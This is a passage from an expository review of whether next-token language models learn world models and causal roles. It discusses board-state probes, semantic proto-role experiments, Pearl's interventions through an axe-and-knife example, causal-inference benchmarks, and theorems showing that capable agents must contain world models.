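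The probe was worst at identifying moves to an occupied square, although these should be the easiest violations to detect because the square's name has already appeared in the list of moves. One possible reason is that legal games never repeat a square, so representing repeated moves clearly would not have helped the network predict the next token during training.

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on labelled examples. They measured how far the hidden state moved from one turn to the next, and found that these steps tended to become shorter after an illegal move. Given one legal and one illegal move, the method would pick out the illegal one about 68% of the time. These results don't show whether the network uses this information about legality to avoid illegal moves.

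### What the failures count against

A model can be useful without including every law of a world. Vafa and colleagues compare their orbit model with Kepler, who predicted the planets' paths from geometry before Newton explained them with forces. Kepler's model would fail a test of gravitational force, but it was a real model of orbits. People also lose track of ordinary situations, as some of Drożdż and Heilbron's human readers did with short stories. A model can therefore track states with only partial knowledge, but contradictory answers about the same state still count against it.

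A model can predict next tokens accurately on familiar sequences without having learned the rules. The shortest-route taxi model, the championship Othello model and the chess models all predicted well on familiar sequences but failed on unusual legal ones. Next-token training therefore doesn't guarantee a complete model of the world, even when a probe can accurately recover the current state.

These results are consistent with the claim that next-token prediction can teach a model to track states. The Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the coherence tests, still made legal moves after detours, and changed its predictions correctly when researchers edited its internal representation of the board. The inductive bias results limit what we can conclude about how such a model uses its knowledge on a new task, and the rule-like neurons limit how general we should take that knowledge to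 be. The chess results show that a model can contain a good record of the board and still choose a move that is illegal given that record.

Training data affects which of these outcomes occurs. Random walks and random games teach a model what is possible, while shortest routes and championship games mostly teach it what people choose to do. Ordinary text is closer to the latter, since people write more about waitresses serving customers than about customers serving waitresses. A language model might therefore track participants well in typical events but poorly in unusual ones.

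Text, however, is far more varied than taxi routes and includes plenty of fiction, mistakes and unlikely events. Some of Drożdż and Heilbron's stories contained invented or unsuitable objects, which are comparable to mild detours. Base models handled these objects much better than the shortest-route taxi model handled a wrong turn.

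## Whether the roles learned are causal

In most English sentences the agent comes before the verb, and the agent also makes the event happen. A model could learn the word order without learning that the agent causes the event. It would still pick out the waiter as the agent in "The waiter spilled the soup", and it might predict a wet tablecloth. But it would have no basis for predicting what would have happened if the waiter had stayed in the kitchen. Tests that only measure whether a model can tell agents from patients can't show whether it has learned the causal relation.

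### Roles as bundles of properties

In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed replacing fixed roles with two clusters of properties, which he called proto-roles. The list below follows the summary in *On the Proto-Role Properties Inferred by Transformer Language Models* by Proietti, Lebani and Lenci.

| A typical agent | A typical patient |
|---|---|
| takes part by choice | changes state |
| is sentient or perceives something | is affected bit by bit as the event goes on |
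| causes an event or a change in another participant | is causally affected by another participant |
| moves relative to another participant | stays still relative to another participant |
| exists independently of the event | does not exist independently of the event |

A participant can have some of these properties and lack others. Someone who builds a house has every property in the left column, and the house has every property in the right column. Someone who fears a dog is sentient but doesn't choose the fear or cause anything, and so is a weaker agent.

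Later researchers turned the properties into questions and had people answer them with ratings. For the spilled soup, they would ask how likely it is that the waiter caused the spilling (instigation), that the waiter chose to be involved (volition), and that the soup was altered (change of state). Instigation and change of state are the most relevant here because they concern which participant causes a change and which undergoes it.

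### Asking models about the properties

Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, put such questions to nine models as true-or-false statements. Some questions made no sense for the participant, such as whether "0.5%" chose to be involved in "retail sales grew 0.5%". The researchers therefore calculated F1 scores in two ways. These are the results for four of the models on the newer of two test sets:

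| Model | Inapplicable questions count as false | Inapplicable questions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters (base) | 16.0 | 23.4 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion (instruction-tuned) | 46.1 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion (base) | 60.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 79.2 |

On the questions that made sense, the OLMo 2 base model did as well as GPT-4o and much better than its tuned version. The researchers confirmed that OLMo 2's public training data didn't contain the test material. This is some of the best evidence that a base model has information about these properties.

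However, the scores may overstate its ability. F1 ignores correct "false" answers, so a model can score well by answering "true" too often. If 60% of the applicable statements were true (an invented figure), a model that always answered "true" would score 75. Answering "true" too often could also explain why OLMo 2 falls behind GPT-4o when inapplicable questions count as false.

Spaulding and colleagues also had GPT-4o label each participant's role, using PropBank's codes for agent and patient, and judge its properties in the same reply. The roles mostly matched the properties:

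| GPT-4o's judgment | Share labelled agent | Share labelled patient |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the event | 90.5% | 6.0% |
| Did not cause the event | 21.2% | 58.1% |
| Changed state | 8.3% | 70.8% |
| Did not change state | 36.0% | 43.8% |

Since GPT-4o had to list the properties before the role, it may have chosen the role to fit what it had just written. Its mistakes are more informative. The wineskins are the patient in a passage that contains "They would break, the wine would spill out", but GPT-4o labelled them the agent in every version of the test that didn't ask about properties, and labelled them correctly only in versions that did. Half of all the patients it mislabelled were the subjects of their sentences, as we would expect if it used a rule of thumb that subjects are agents.

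Asking GPT-4o about participants' properties didn't generally help it label their roles. When it labelled all of a verb's participants together, the extra questions lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to between 89.0% and 91.5%. Its role labels can also disagree with its judgments about causes. It labelled some computer screens as the agent of *displayed* even after answering that they hadn't caused the event.

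### Reading the properties from a verb

Proietti and colleagues looked for the properties inside four older models. They took the hidden state of each verb and trained a linear map from it to people's ratings of 14 properties of the verb's subject or object. They then measured how well the predicted ratings correlated with the real ones for each verb:

| Model | Training | Subject's properties | Object's properties |
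|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | Masked words | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| DistilBERT | Masked words | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | Next token | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Next token | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The next-token models do worst on objects, which usually follow the verb in English, so when GPT-2 processes *spilled*, it can only predict the soup. Model size made little difference, even though GPT-2 XL has about 21 times as many parameters as this Pythia model.

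Vectors of random numbers gave correlations of about zero, but that baseline is easy to beat. The verb alone reveals a lot about its participants. For example, people who *murder* usually do so by choice, whereas *sneezing* is usually involuntary. A map could therefore do fairly well using only the verb, without any information about the particular event.

The properties closest to causation were also among the hardest to predict. For subjects, the maps predicted awareness well in all four models but predicted instigation poorly in every model except BERT. For objects, change of state was the worst-predicted property in all four. This may be because people's ratings of change of state vary less or agree less, so the poor predictions aren't clear evidence that the models lack the information.

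A second experiment used pairs like "Jennifer baked the potatoes" and "The potatoes baked". The maps generally gave the subjects of sentences like the first higher ratings for instigation, volition and awareness, as Dowty's theory predicts. But in the next-token models, any difference at *baked* must come from the earlier words, and the information that Jennifer is a person and potatoes are food would be enough to produce it.

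### Why observed text may not fix causes

A model could score perfectly on instigation just by learning which nouns and verbs people describe as causes, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the roles it learned are causal. A stronger test is whether it can predict what would happen if something were different, though training on text may not determine the answer.

A modified version of the knife and axe example from Elman and McRae's simulations can illustrate this. Suppose that in a model's training texts, every axe wound happens in a forest and every knife wound in a restaurant. The axe wounds are fatal 90% of the time and the knife wounds 4% of the time. The axe wounds might be deadlier because axes cut deep or because forests are far from hospitals.

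| Wound | Probability of death if depth matters | Probability of death if distance matters | Appears in the texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe, in a forest | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Knife, in a restaurant | 0.04 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Knife, in a forest | 0.04 | 0.90 | No |
| Axe, in a restaurant | 0.90 | 0.04 | No |

If there are equally many texts of each kind, a model has an average loss of 0.25 on the outcome whichever explanation it follows. The loss therefore gives gradient descent no basis for favouring either explanation, however much of this text there is. The model's architecture might still favour one of them, regardless of which is true.

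A few exceptions may not solve the problem. Suppose the texts also describe some knife wounds in forests, and only 4% of these are fatal. This would suggest that the axe is to blame, but the people with knives may have been picnicking beside a road while the people with axes were working deep in the forest. Distance from a hospital could then still explain every death.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation separates the two questions involved. P(death | knife) is the probability of death among people who happened to have a knife. P(death | do(knife)) is the probability if someone made everyone use a knife, whatever they would otherwise have used. Pearl calls this forced change an intervention. If distance affects both the choice of tool and the chance of death, and nothing else does, then within the forest

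P(death | do(knife)) = Σ_d P(d) · P(death | knife, d)

where d is the distance from a hospital. Say that 90% of the forest wounds happen far from a hospital and 10% near the road. If distance is what kills, the result is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 0.81, even though only 4% of the observed knife wounds in forests were fatal. If depth is what kills, the answer is 0.04. The texts still fit both explanations, because none of them describes a knife wound far from a hospital.

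An intervention in Pearl's sense changes something in the world, such as the tool in someone's hand. Editing a network's hidden states, as in the experiments on Othello-GPT's representation of the board, changes the model instead. Such an edit could show that a language model uses a feature for *axe* to predict death, but a model that had learned only that axes and deaths go together could use the feature in the same way.

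### Text that reports experiments and explanations

The forest texts are unusually uninformative about causes. Real writing includes reports of experiments, such as doctors giving a drug to randomly chosen patients, and explanations, such as "He would have lived if the hospital had been closer." *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental results for someone who only reads them. A language model's training data can likewise include the results of experiments the model didn't perform.

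In one experiment, a small transformer learned to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables linked by a new set of causal relationships. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see how the others responded, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. The transformer was trained only to predict the expert's actions, a task similar to next-token prediction.

In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D strongly affected E, and the transformer could carry out its own interventions. It detected the link and achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. So it had learned a way of finding causes that worked on a link it had never seen. But it succeeded because it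 could experiment during the test, which a model reading about the forest can't do.

Another experiment is closer to the axe problem. Agents had to choose the odd one out among several objects. In training, the right object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. When a later test separated the features, the agents whose explanations had mentioned shape chose by shape. A sentence such as "The axe wound was too deep to survive" could have a similar effect on a language model.

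Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, on a text version of the task. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model then had to discover by experiment that a third feature mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. This shows that prediction training can enable a model to pick up an experimental strategy from a few examples, though not that the model would use the strategy without them. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features.

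### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models can't be causal. They explain apparent successes using structural causal models, which are sets of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. Text contains statements *about* such models, for example that deep wounds cause death. The researchers conjecture that a language model learns correlations between these statements and then recites them.

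In the axe example, a model like this could say that deep wounds kill if it had read that they do, but it could not work out the cause of a death that no one had explained. Lampinen and colleagues reply that we shouldn't assume a model is reciting, since Chinchilla handled a feature that had never been the right answer in its examples. The two positions are compatible for much of what models know. A causal fact learned from an explanation is still useful for prediction, and people learn most of their medicine the same way. The disagreement matters for new cases, where the model has no explanation to recite.

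Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test that removes familiar facts by using letters for the variables. Each question lists which variables are correlated, rules out hidden variables, and asks whether a causal claim must be true. Here are two examples of the reasoning involved:

- A and C are each correlated with B, but are independent of each other. Then A and C must both cause B, because a chain such as A → B → C would make A and C correlated.
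- A, B and C are all correlated, but A and C become independent once B is known. Then A may cause B, or B may cause A, so neither claim follows.

The 17 existing models that Jin and colleagues tested did badly. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1, while an older GPT-3 model that accepted every claim scored 26.4. Training on more than 200,000 examples raised GPT-2 XL's score to 94.3, but it fell to 60.3 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 44.0 when they renamed the variables. GPT-2 XL had evidently learned patterns in the questions more than the rules for answering them.

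Those results come from 2023 models, and current models are much better at reasoning. Even in 2024, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, improved the scores of five models by prompting them to follow a standard procedure for finding causes step by step. The improvement held when they reworded the questions or renamed the variables. The poor early scores were therefore partly due to the prompts. They are also weak evidence about everyday causal knowledge, since many people who know why axes are dangerous would fail the same test.

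### What the theorems about agents require

Several recent theorems show that sufficiently capable systems must contain a model of their environment. These results may not apply to language models, because next-token training doesn't guarantee what the theorems assume.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a system that makes a decision and receives a score. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one. They prove that if the system has low regret after a large range of interventions on its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If its regret is zero, the model is exact in almost all cases.

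The proof works by finding the points where the best decision changes. Suppose a system has to guess whether someone with an axe wound in the forest will die. It is told that, with probability q, someone will have swapped the axe for a knife beforehand. If depth is what kills, the chance of death is

(1 − q) × 0.90 + q × 0.04

The probability of death falls below one half when q passes about 0.47, and a system with no regret must then switch its guess from death to survival. If distance causes the death, the system should never switch. We can therefore tell from its guesses which explanation it has learned.

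This theorem covers ordinary prediction tasks, in which the system doesn't act on the world, but it requires good performance after many interventions. Next-token training rewards only good average predictions on text that people wrote. A model can have the lowest possible loss on the forest texts and still be wrong about a knife wound far from a hospital. Richens and Everitt point out that no training incentive can produce a causal model that the training data doesn't determine. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, but it also assumes that the agent can adapt to distribution shifts.

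*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent that can reach many different goals in one environment. The world model here is the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the paper extracts it from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. For example, an agent about to drop 50 glasses could be asked to choose between the goal that at most 30 break and the goal that more than 30 break. If glasses break 70% of the time, a good agent will choose "more than 30". As the number in the goals is raised, the agent will switch to "at most" at about 35, and dividing 35 by 50 gives roughly 70%.

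Suppose the agent's chance of reaching any goal with up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with 501. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves similar results for agents that sometimes choose at random and for environments that agents can only partly see.

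This kind of model may still not specify what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can reach all its goals without knowing which of two simultaneous features of a situation causes the other. They also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes needs no world model, because it can choose the best action without knowing the exact probabilities.

A next-token model isn't an agent of either kind, because its training doesn't give it goals in the world the text describes. It may still learn transition probabilities from text about actions and their results, but these theorems don't show that it must. They apply more naturally to language models that developers have trained further to carry out long tasks.
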